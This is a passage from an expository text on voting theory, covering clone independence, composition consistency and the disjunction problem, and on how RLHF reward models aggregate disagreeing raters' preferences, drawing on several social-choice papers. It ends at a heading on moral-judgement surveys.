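Options are *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other, even if voters disagree about which is better. The two pools are clones, and merging them is harmless, if all their supporters prefer both pools to the library and all the library's supporters put both pools last.

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, turned this idea into a test. A rule is *independent of clones* if removing one of a group of clones never changes whether the winner comes from that group, and never changes which option wins if the winner comes from outside it. Plurality and the Borda count fail the test. Three well-known rules pass it:

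- *Instant runoff* repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places among those that remain.
- *Ranked pairs* goes through the majority results from the largest margin to the smallest, and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- *Schulze's rule* looks at chains of majority wins and measures a chain by its smallest margin. The winner has a chain to each rival at least as strong as the rival's best chain back.

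Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all pick the film for the eleven friends from the first section, whose majority preferences form a cycle. Instant runoff eliminates the restaurant, and its two supporters move to the film. Ranked pairs accepts the concert's win over the restaurant (9 to 2) and the film's win over the concert (7 to 4), then skips the restaurant's win over the film (6 to 5). Schulze's rule compares chains of wins by their smallest margin, which is 3 for the film's chain through the concert to the restaurant and 1 for the restaurant's direct win over the film.

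Suppose we add a later showing of the same film, and everyone ranks it just below the first. The three rules still pick the first showing. The Borda winner changes from the concert, which had led 13 to 12, to the first showing, which now leads 23 to 17.

Tideman found that instant runoff satisfies independence of clones, but *Cloning in Elections* (2014) points out that it can eliminate an option that would beat every other one head to head, and that an option can lose because some voters moved it up their ballots. Tideman devised ranked pairs to satisfy independence of clones and always elect an option that beats all others. His original version violated independence of clones in a small set of cases. Zavist and Tideman (1989) fixed this in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* by adding a rule for breaking ties.

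### Which clone should win?

When a group of clones wins, *composition consistency* requires the voting rule to pick the member it would have picked if the group had been the whole ballot. Independence of clones doesn't specify which member should win.

Suppose that of 100 voters, 28 rank *a*, *a*′, *b*, 34 rank *a*′, *a*, *b*, and 38 rank *b*, *a*, *a*′. Instant runoff eliminates *a*, which has only 28 first places, and *a*′ then beats *b* by 62 to 38. But 66 voters prefer *a* to *a*′, so instant runoff fails composition consistency. Ranked pairs picks *a*, and with suitable tie-breaking it always satisfies composition consistency. Schulze's rule can leave two clones tied even when a majority prefers one of them.

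The difference between independence of clones and composition consistency also matters for rules that return a lottery. In an example from *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), *a* and *b* each win with probability one half until *b* gets a clone. Independence of clones requires only that *a* keep its half. Composition consistency also requires *b* and its clone to divide the other half in the same proportion as in a vote between the two of them. If that vote would give them probabilities of two thirds and one third, they get one third and one sixth in the full vote.

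Both conditions differ from *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the version that Dasgupta and Maskin use, a winner must still win if any losing option drops out. In their example, the Borda count violates this condition and also independence of clones, because the option that drops out is next to the winner on every ballot. In the friends' vote, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all pick the film, but if the concert drops out, the restaurant beats the film by 6 to 5. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but not independence of clones, because the concert wasn't a clone of either the film or the restaurant.

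Any rule that follows the majority between two options has this problem in a three-way cycle. Whichever option wins, one of the others would beat it head to head, so removing the third changes the winner. Independence of clones is a weaker condition, which is why some rules can satisfy it for every profile.

### Near-clones in real elections

Perfect clones are unlikely in a large election, because a few voters will usually put some other candidate between any two. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them side by side and by the average number of candidates that voters put between them. The second measure can be large even when the first is small. If nine of ten voters rank two candidates side by side and the tenth puts 98 others between them, the first measure is 10% and the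 second is 9.8.

Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, none of the three clone-independent rules stays independent of near-clones, however close the near-clones are on either measure. With three candidates, the rules meet a weaker version of the condition if few enough voters separate the near-clones. The negative result concerns the worst case. When only a few ballots separate two candidates, those ballots can change the winner only if some tally is already close to a tie.

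In Delemazure's data from local Scottish elections, small jury deliberations and figure skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner, especially under clone-independent rules. So a proof about perfect clones is a reasonable guide to how a rule usually treats near-clones, but not a guarantee.

### One culprit among three suspects

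Duplicates and mergers matter in a different way when there is a correct answer. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and each of 1,000 people independently votes for the culprit with probability 0.4 and for each innocent suspect with probability 0.3. Each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, but the culprit gets about 400 votes and the others about 300 each, so the culprit comes first more than 99.9% of the time.

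Christian List and Robert Goodin proved the general result in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). If voters are independent, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, then the correct option is the most likely plurality winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. Voters who only do better than random guessing can still elect a wrong option. For example, if each voter names the culprit with probability 0.35, one innocent suspect with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.2, each does better than a one-in-three guess, but a large group will almost always accuse the wrong person.

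Now suppose the group with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 votes only on whether the actual culprit is guilty. If people vote "yes" only when that suspect is their best guess, about 60% vote "no" and the culprit goes free. Separate votes clear the other two suspects as well, so the group concludes that nobody did it. The "yes" totals are still about 400, 300 and 300, so the group could identify the culprit by comparing them, but it errs by checking only whether each total exceeds half the votes.

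People might also interpret the question differently. Someone who gives the suspects a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being guilty can honestly answer "no" to every question, because each suspect is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If everybody reasons like this, all the totals are zero and don't show which suspect people think is most likely to be guilty.

The philosopher David Estlund calls this the *disjunction problem* in *Democratic Authority* (2008). "Not this suspect" is a disjunction because it means "this other one or that other one". Many political votes have the same form. For example, a vote against a tax plan lumps together the current system and every rival plan. Voters may be better than chance at choosing from the full list and still be wrong more than half the time on the yes-or-no question. This counts against defences of democracy that assume voters are right more than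 half the time on such questions.

List and Goodin's theorem avoids the difficulty only if the ballot lists the options at the right level of detail. Suppose the police unknowingly list the culprit twice, once by name and once by an alias. If the 40% of voters who suspect him split evenly between the two entries, each gets 20%, and an innocent suspect comes first with 30%. A clone-independent rule would prevent this if voters ranked the two entries next to each other, but voters who don't know about the alias have no reason to do that.

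### Reward models rank by Borda count

RLHF shares the Borda count's weakness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when developers fit one reward model to pooled comparisons from people who disagree, the fitted scores rank answers by how often each one is preferred to the others on average, which is a form of Borda count.

The proof needs four conditions:

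1. There is no limit to the number of comparisons.
2. All pairs of answers are equally likely to come up.
3. The reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores of similar answers.
4. The fit includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument that covers unequal sampling too. Let *D* be the distribution from which both answers in each comparison come, and let *B*(*y*) be the probability that a random rater prefers answer *y* to an answer drawn from *D*. If a best fit with finite scores exists, then at that fit

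*B*(*y*) = average over *z* drawn from *D* of exp(*r*(*y*)) / (exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*z*))).

The right-hand side is the win rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for *y*. If it were below the observed rate, raising *y*'s score would improve the fit. For a fixed set of opponents' scores, the predicted rate rises with *r*(*y*), so answers with higher win rates must have higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo and report that several others later rediscovered it.

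A majority can therefore outweigh a minority that has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that uses customer feedback to train an assistant for college applicants. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, so most users gain a little, while poorer applicants may lose information they need to afford college.

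The equation also depends on *D*, so the mix of answers can change the ranking even if nobody changes their mind. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three answers and three types of rater. The first type, 40% of the total, tends to prefer *a* to *b* to *c*. A second type (30%) tends to prefer *c* to *a* to *b*, and a third (30%) *b* to *c* to *a*. Pooling their noisy choices gives these win rates:

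| Answer | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Average | Average after duplicating *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| *b* | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| *c* | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The reward model ranks *a* first when the three answers are equally common, but *b* first if *c* appears twice. *b* usually beats *c* and *a* usually loses to it, so each extra copy of *c* adds a likely win for *b* and a likely loss for *a*. If *a* and *b* remain equally common, *b* overtakes *a* once *c* makes up more than about 42% of the answers. Unlike the duplicate in the earlier Borda example, this copy of *c* is just as good as the original.

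The mix would not matter if a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fitted all the pooled win rates exactly, because an answer with a higher score would do better against every opponent. No set of scores can fit the example, because *a* usually beats *b*, *b* usually beats *c*, and *c* usually beats *a*. Duplicates are therefore a danger mainly where raters disagree in ways that one scale can't capture.

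Many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this leads to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Duplication still changes the result in this example. Each answer wins one contest at first, but after *c* is duplicated, *b* wins two, *a* still wins one, and each copy of *c* wins one and ties one.

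### Giving crowded answers less weight

Raters rarely see exact copies, but a language model can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define clones by the distance between the vectors that represent the answers. For any set of answers and any tolerance δ, they require a distance ε small enough that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ. The scores of the new answer and its neighbour must also differ by at most δ. The ordinary way of fitting a reward model fails this test, as the example of *a*, *b* and *c* shows.

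They propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents:

1. Choose a space that contains the vectors of all possible answers.
2. Assign each point in the space to the nearest answer in the data.
3. Give each answer a weight *w* equal to its share of the space.
4. Multiply the contribution of each comparison to the fit by the weights of both answers.

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and has answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the weights of the first two fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-copy gets 0.395, for a total of 0.42, not much more than the third had alone.

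The weighted fit minimises

−Σ *w*(*x*)*w*(*y*) *p*(*x*, *y*) log *P*(*x*, *y*) + (λ/2) Σ *w*(*x*)*r*(*x*)²,

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the observed share of raters who prefer *x* to *y*, *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and λ sets the size of the penalty on large scores. The first sum runs over pairs of answers and the second over single answers. The resulting scores rank answers by their weighted average win rates. If *c* and its copy divide the weight that *c* had alone, *a* stays ahead of *b*. When the answers already have equal weights, the ranking is the same as under the ordinary method.

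Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method meets their requirement if the data reflect the true win rates and no rater's opinion changes abruptly between nearby answers. Their bound on the change in scores shrinks with the square root of the distance between an answer and its copy, so dividing that distance by four halves the bound.

A test of the weighted method used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and to play three types of visitor with different interests. The first dataset contained 1,000 comparisons. The second was the same size but also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-duplicates of those about food. With the ordinary method, romance scored highest in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted method, the average score for each topic hardly changed between the two datasets.

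The visitors' interests follow the same cycle as the raters' preferences in the example above, so the experiment was set up to produce the problem. Procaccia and colleagues say that it provides no evidence of how common the problem is. But it suggests that the method can work outside the conditions of the theorem. The theorem assumes that every pair is compared many times, while each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison.

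### Who decides which answers are alike?

Halpern and colleagues object that the guarantee holds only once someone has chosen the vectors, the distance measure and the space. In an election, the ballots show which options are clones, but in RLHF each rater compares only a few answers, so a similarity measure has to replace the missing rankings.

That measure can be wrong in either direction. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and a vector model might place them close together, although a rater who knows the drug would judge them very differently. The same advice in two languages might be placed far apart and counted as separate answers. Near-copies also cause trouble when the reward model must be a simple function of the vectors. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses a near-copy to construct such a case, in which the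 fitted scores contradict a preference that all voters share.

The choice of space also affects the weights. Suppose the possible answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the data contain answers at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their weights are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. If the line instead runs from 0 to 2, the weight of the answer at 0.9 rises to about 0.73, even though the data are the same. An unusual answer can thus gain a lot of influence because it has few neighbours. In the Paris experiment, however, Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with other choices of space.

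It is also debatable whether developers should remove the effect of frequency altogether. If an AI system's users mostly ask for and receive one kind of answer, the most important comparisons may be between that kind and the others. The case for weighting is stronger when the number of versions depends on how developers happened to sample the data.

Another approach, the *maximal lottery*, needs no measure of similarity. It is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average when raters compare an answer drawn from each. Some newer training methods, known as Nash learning from human feedback, optimize for it directly instead of fitting scores. For *a*, *b* and *c* above, the probabilities are about 42%, 15% and 42%. If an exact copy of *c* were added, the two copies would share *c*'s 42% and the other probabilities would not change.

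Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can still change a maximal lottery, however close the copy is to the original. Suppose one answer beats all the others, so the lottery always picks it. If we add a paraphrase that 50.1% of raters prefer to the original, and that does as well against everything else, the lottery always picks the paraphrase instead. Here the change hardly matters, because users get almost the same answer.

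## What does a learned vector representation do to pooled preferences?

In a reward model, the learned vectors themselves determine which answers count as alike. The model computes a score in two steps. An *encoder*, usually a pretrained language model, turns a prompt *x* and an answer *y* into a vector φ(*x*, *y*). A *score head* *g* then turns the vector into a single number:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(φ(*x*, *y*)).

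Two answers with the same vector give *g* the same input, so they must get the same score, even if every rater prefers one of them. Answers with different vectors may not get independent scores either, because the head is often a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. With a weighted sum, an answer whose vector lies halfway between two others must get a score halfway between theirs.

### Three answers in a circle

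Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens to pooled preferences as the vectors separate more answers. Their example has three equally common answers to one prompt. Raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time.

They judge a reward model by its *excess loss*, which measures how far its predicted win rates are from the true ones. If raters prefer one answer to another with probability *p* and the model predicts *q*, the excess loss on that pair is

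*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The unit is the *nat*, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

If the first and third answers share a vector, the model must predict an even split between them. Against the second answer, the first wins two thirds of the time and the third wins one third, so together they win half the time on average. The model therefore does best by giving all three answers the same score, which leaves an excess loss of *D*(2/3 ‖ 1/2), or about 0.057 nats, on every pair of different answers. Dong and colleagues draw the two answers in a comparison independently, so a third of the draws pair an answer with itself and have no excess loss. The average excess loss over all draws is about 0.038 nats.

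If each answer has its own vector, the model can give the three answers any scores. All three have the same average win rate, and since Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, the best fit still gives them equal scores. The excess loss is again about 0.038 nats. No other scores would lower it, because the differences between scores must sum to zero around the cycle, while matching each of the three win rates would require a difference of ln 2, or about 0.69.

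### Embedding loss and agreement cost

For any pair of answers, let *p̃* be the average win rate over all the pairs that have the same two vectors. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss is exactly the sum of two averages:

excess loss = average of *D*(*p* ‖ *p̃*) + average of *D*(*p̃* ‖ *q*).

They call the first term the *embedding loss*, because it measures the detail that disappears when answers share a vector. The second is the *agreement cost*, which measures how badly a single set of scores fits the win rates that remain. The proof is short:

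1. Write ln(*p*/*q*) as ln(*p*/*p̃*) + ln(*p̃*/*q*), and split the other logarithm in the same way.
2. The terms that compare *p* with *p̃* add up to *D*(*p* ‖ *p̃*).
3. In the other terms, *p̃* and *q* are the same for all pairs with the same two vectors. Averaging over those pairs replaces *p* with *p̃*, which gives *D*(*p̃* ‖ *q*).

In the circle, all 0.038 nats are embedding loss when two answers are merged and agreement cost when they are separated.

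Dong and colleagues argue that richer vectors reduce the embedding loss but raise the agreement cost by exposing more comparisons that no scores can fit. They conclude that the largest representation, like the smallest, can be worse than something in between. But as long as the score head can be any function, a finer encoding never raises the lowest achievable total loss. If the finer encoding separates every pair of answers that the coarser one separates, the coarse vector is some function *h* of the fine one. Any reward *g*(φ_coarse) then equals *g*(*h*(φ_fine)), so it is also available on the finer encoding. At the best fit, the agreement cost therefore can't rise by more than the embedding loss falls. Any rise comes from disagreement among raters that was counted as embedding loss under the coarse encoding.

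### How a limit on scores creates an intermediate optimum

The paper's lower bound on excess loss applies only to rewards whose predicted win rate for every pair is no further from one half than *p̃* is. This condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, depends on the encoding and can become much stricter as the encoding gets finer.

Suppose ten raters rank three equally common answers. Four rank them A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, one ranks them A, C, B and one ranks them C, B, A. A ties with B and with C at 5 to 5, and B beats C by 8 to 2. The lowest achievable excess losses, in nats, are:

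| Encoding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost, any scores | Total, any scores | Total under the paper's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three share a vector | 0.043 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| A and B share a vector | 0.023 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Three separate vectors | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.043 |

When the scores are free, the total falls with each refinement. Under the paper's limit, it falls and then rises again, so the intermediate optimum in the last column comes entirely from the limit. Raters split evenly between A and B and between A and C, so with separate vectors all three must have the same score, although 80% of raters prefer B to C. The coarser encoding, which mixes A with B, allows the scores of B and C to differ.

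For rewards that obey the limit, the lower bound is

excess loss ≥ 2*e* + (ℓ²/2) × *P*.

Here *e* is the average squared difference between *p* and *p̃*. *P* is the probability that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which every *p̃* is at least ½ + δ, with each cycle weighted by *p̃*(1 − *p̃*) for its most lopsided pair. The margin δ is any number between 0 and ½, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the score difference that corresponds to a win rate of ½ + δ. The first part uses Pinsker's inequality, *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) ≥ 2(*p* − *q*)². The second part follows from the circle argument. Around a cycle, the score differences that correspond to the three win rates add up to at least 3ℓ, but actual score differences add up to zero, so the model must get at least one of the three win rates wrong.

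For the circle with win rates of two thirds, the bound is about 0.037 when two answers share a vector and about 0.012 when every answer has its own vector. The true minimum loss is 0.038 in both cases.

Dong and colleagues also prove that *e* can't rise as the encoding gets finer, and that *P* is at least a constant minus 3*e*/δ². Together, these results give a lower bound of the form "constant minus *ke*", where *k* is at least 22 whatever the margin. This bound rises as the encoding gets finer only because it is looser for coarse encodings. A coarse encoding can't do better than the best fit on the finest one, so it can't avoid the loss that cycles cause.

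All of this assumes that the encodings are nested, meaning that answers with the same vector in the finer encoding also have the same vector in the coarser one. That holds when developers add coordinates to an existing vector. Two separately trained reward models may each distinguish answers that the other encodes identically, and then the larger one can be worse.

### Jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues

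Dong and colleagues measured both terms on simulated raters and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They converted Jester and Sushi into pairwise preferences and represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders. For each number of dimensions, they grouped the items that shared a vector and fitted one score per group.

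The embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as dimensions were added. The total was "often" lowest at an intermediate dimension, though for MT-Bench the paper says only that it may be. The paper plots the losses without stating their values, so it gives no figure for how much an intermediate dimension would reduce the total.

The procedure, as described, rules out two explanations for an intermediate minimum. Restricted rewards can't be the cause, because each group's score was fitted freely, without the limit that the theorem requires. Overfitting to a small sample can't be the cause either, because Dong and colleagues computed the loss on the full datasets and held out no comparisons for testing. If the groups were nested and the fits exact, the total loss could not have risen.

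The remaining explanations are fits that stopped short of the minimum, groups that were not nested, or, for the simulated raters, sampling error. Incomplete fitting seems the most likely. Dong and colleagues used gradient descent, which adjusts scores in small steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.05 and then decayed. When a group splits into ten, each new score affects about a tenth as many comparisons, so the same schedule may leave it further from its best value. The paper does not establish which explanation is right.

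The same experiments covered *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implied score depends on how much more likely training has made it. The cause is clearer here because Dong and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, without refitting them to the finer encoding. In the circle, for example, fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1 have an excess loss of about 0.19 nats. Merging all three answers averages the scores to zero and cuts the loss to 0.038. Refitting the scores would do the same.

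A more familiar argument for smaller vectors is that a model with many dimensions can fit chance patterns in its training comparisons and then do worse on new ones. Such overfitting could make an intermediate number of dimensions truly optimal, but testing this would require comparisons that the model had not been fitted to.

Dong and colleagues also study repeated training, in which each round refits the vectors and scores and then makes high-scoring answers more common. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and that the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have equal scores. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose. But they measured the loss on a different mix of answers each round, so the increase doesn't mean the model got worse at scoring the original ones.

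Standard RLHF also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, training with this penalty ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results, where *r* is the answer's score and β sets the strength of training. This process converges even though the scores differ.

### When the score is a weighted sum

Even when every answer has its own vector, a simple score head can't give each one whatever score fits best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced *linear social choice* to study this. In this model, each answer has a known feature vector, and each voter ranks answers by their own weighted sum of the features. The aggregation rule must also produce a single set of weights. The vectors capture everything voters care about, so any failure comes from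 how the rule combines their preferences.

Ge and colleagues test rules against two conditions. *Pareto optimality*, which comes from Arrow, requires the collective ranking to follow any unanimous preference. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if some set of weights produces that ranking. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting violates both conditions, as does fitting with any other loss from a broad family that includes most of the convex losses in common use.

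In a version of their counterexample, the two features are "detail" and "clarity". Two thirds of voters value both equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about clarity.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and clarity a weight of zero. The comparisons show that the majority ranks the answers *a*, *b*, *c* and the minority ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, but not how much better each answer is than the next. The fitted scores are therefore equally spaced. Detail already falls in equal steps from 2 to 1 to 0, so giving clarity any weight would not improve the fit.

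Now suppose there is another alternative, *c*′, with 0.01 less detail than *c* and 0.02 more clarity. The majority prefers *c*′ because the gain in clarity outweighs the loss of detail, and the minority prefers it because it has less detail. But the fitted weights give *c*′ a slightly lower score than *c*, which violates Pareto optimality because all voters prefer *c*′. The fitted ranking also violates majority consistency, because equal weights on detail and clarity would reproduce the majority's whole ranking. To keep the comparisons balanced, the full counterexample also adds near-copies of *a* and *b*, which barely change the fit if they are close enough.

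The gap between *c* and *c*′ is too small to matter, but the same weights apply to every answer the system might produce. An answer with 2 units less detail than *c* and 4 units more clarity would also please everyone, but its score would be 0.94 lower than *c*'s. With β at 2, ideal RLHF training would cut its odds relative to *c* by a factor of about 6.5.

The weighted sum causes the Pareto failure. If every answer could have its own score and all pairs were equally common, Bradley–Terry fitting would rank answers by Borda count, which always preserves unanimous preferences. But the Borda count can violate majority consistency, so that failure can occur even without vectors.

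Ge and colleagues replace individual votes with the majority's choice on each pair. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule using only majority preferences can satisfy Pareto optimality. They then construct a rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, that satisfies both conditions. It works from rankings of a fixed list of answers, so adopting it would require giving up the usual way of training a reward model.

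### Richer score heads and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers could keep the usual training and still respect unanimous preferences. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Three principles can easily agree on a comparison, whereas large groups of human raters are seldom unanimous. A reward model that ranks a less helpful and more toxic answer higher is clearly wrong.

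They attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When voters disagree about a comparison, a large score gap in either direction is penalized because it makes some of the votes very improbable, so disputed comparisons keep the weights from growing. Within that limit, comparisons between very different answers, or in directions that occur often, influence the weights most, while a unanimous preference between two nearly identical answers has almost no influence.

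A more flexible score head does not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, there is a set of answers on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. For polynomials of degree two, eight answers and three voters are enough. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks. Each proof fixes a type of function and then constructs data on which it fails. The problem may not occur on a given dataset, and a flexible enough head could give that dataset's answers the scores that fit best without any restriction on the function.

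Changing the data works better, at least in an ideal case. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, at least two voters have different priorities, and the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best fit then respects every unanimous preference, including those between answers that nobody has compared.

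The proof uses the symmetry of the data. For weights of a given size, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the voter's own. If the fit got a unanimous preference wrong, tilting the weights towards the change that everyone likes, while keeping their size fixed, would reduce their angle to every voter's weights. This would lower the loss, so the original fit could not have been the best.

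The detail and clarity example is far from this ideal. In every comparison among *a*, *b* and *c*, the answer with more detail has at least as much clarity, so voters never have to give up one feature for the other, as they do when choosing between *c* and *c*′. Covering the directions evenly is still not enough if the differences are longer in some directions than in others, and Hollender and Kraiczy give a case with two groups of voters in which the fit still fails.

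Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. They could even out the directions by giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or by collecting more of them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest this kind of reweighting but don't prove that it works on a finite dataset. The reweighting also depends on the vectors, because stretching one feature changes which directions count as evenly covered. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a vector space has any natural standard of evenness.

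Majority consistency still fails with perfectly even data, though this may not matter much. If 51% of voters have one set of priorities and 49% have another, the condition requires the reward model to adopt the first set completely, and to switch to the second if two voters in a hundred change sides. A compromise between the two seems at least as reasonable.

### How much welfare rankings can lose

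A rule can satisfy both conditions and still choose an alternative that is worth much less to voters than the best one. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies this loss when each alternative is a vector of *d* features and each voter assigns weights to those features. Features and weights are nonnegative, and each alternative's features sum to 1, as do each voter's weights. Each voter's weights must also be a mixture of the alternatives' vectors, which guarantees that every voter gets some value from at least one alternative. The rule receives voters' complete rankings but not the values behind them.

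Under these assumptions, distortion is limited even if voters have no public spirit, and the guarantees depend on *d* and not on the number of alternatives or voters:

| Type of rule | Distortion of the best possible rule |
|---|---|
| Uses chance and knows the vectors | Of order √*d* |
| Uses chance without knowing the vectors | At most of order *d* |
| Doesn't use chance and knows the vectors | Between order *d*² and order *d*³ |

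Going from 100 features to 400 doubles √*d* but multiplies *d*² by 16.

The rule that achieves order √*d* flips a coin. On heads, it draws a committee of √*d* alternatives by lottery and picks a random member. The lottery ensures that, for any alternative *x*, on average at most *n*/√*d* of the *n* voters prefer *x* to every committee member. On tails, the rule draws an alternative from a probability distribution that gives every voter an expected value of at least 1/*d*.

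Let *W* be the total welfare of the best alternative. Voters who prefer it to the whole committee account for at most *n*/√*d* of *W* on average, because nobody values anything at more than 1. Every other voter likes some committee member at least as much, and the rule picks that member with probability 1/√*d*. Expected welfare is therefore at least (*W* − *n*/√*d*)/√*d* = *W*/√*d* − *n*/*d* if the coin lands heads, and at least *n*/*d* if it lands tails. The average is at least *W*/(2√*d*), so the distortion is at most 2√*d*. With 100 features, the best alternative's welfare is at most 20 times the rule's expected welfare.

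The bound doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, so adding paraphrases doesn't weaken it. Plurality lacks this protection because paraphrases can split the vote. Suppose there are ten features, and 100 voters who care only about the first split their votes evenly among 100 identical alternatives that offer only that feature. Two other voters care equally about the remaining nine features, and both vote for an alternative that offers those nine in equal amounts. That alternative wins with two votes, since each of the others gets one. Its total value is only 2/9, while any of the 100 copies would have had a total value of 100, 450 times as much.

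Shortening the vector doesn't reduce distortion if it removes a feature that people care about. The bound holds only if voters' values are weighted sums of the features in the vector, and removing such a feature breaks that assumption. The model also excludes voters who dislike a feature, such as the minority in the detail and clarity example.

### One or two answers from each person

Complete rankings are unrealistic when the possible answers are endless. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask how much one can learn from a large population when each person makes only one or two comparisons. They again assume that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size. They also assume that, for any chosen direction, the organiser can find a pair of answers that differ in that direction.

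One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average value. Suppose the organiser asks each person to compare two answers that differ in a random direction, and records an arrow from the rejected answer to the chosen one. Each person's arrow is more likely to point roughly in the direction of their own weights. Averaged over all directions, the parts perpendicular to those weights cancel, leaving an arrow proportional to the weights. The average over everybody is therefore proportional to the population's average weights, which determine the average value of every answer.

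However, single comparisons can't show how much people disagree. For example, half of one population might like detail and half dislike it, while nobody cares about clarity. In another population, half might like clarity and half dislike it, while nobody cares about detail. Both populations split evenly on almost any comparison, so an organiser who collects one comparison per person can't tell them apart, however many people take part. Yet a very detailed answer would delight half of the first population and annoy the other half, but leave everybody in the second indifferent.

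Asking each person for a second comparison solves this. Suppose one answer in each pair is much more detailed, and that answer is also slightly clearer in the first pair but slightly less clear in the second. In the first population, everybody who chooses the more detailed answer in one pair also chooses it in the other, while in the second population, everybody who chooses it in one pair rejects it in the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights, not just its spread. A single comparison is also enough if people can say whether their preference is strong.

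With that information, the organiser can penalise answers that people value very unequally, or choose several answers that together serve different groups. The number of people needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired accuracy. The result for two comparisons also holds for people who answer with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

These results are more optimistic than the distortion bounds because the organiser chooses the questions. Rankings of a fixed list show only that one answer is better than another, while comparisons in every direction reveal how each feature trades off against the others. The method also requires a record of which two comparisons came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep rater identifiers, so a rater's judgements can't be linked to one another, even if that person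 judged hundreds of pairs.

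## What do surveys of moral judgement miss when they fix the features?

Linear social choice assumes that the feature vectors contain everything people care about. Researchers who survey moral judgements have to choose those features. They describe imaginary people using a few of them and ask respondents whom to save or treat. The answers show how respondents trade the chosen features against each other, but considerations the researchers left out can still affect the answers.

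### A car without brakes

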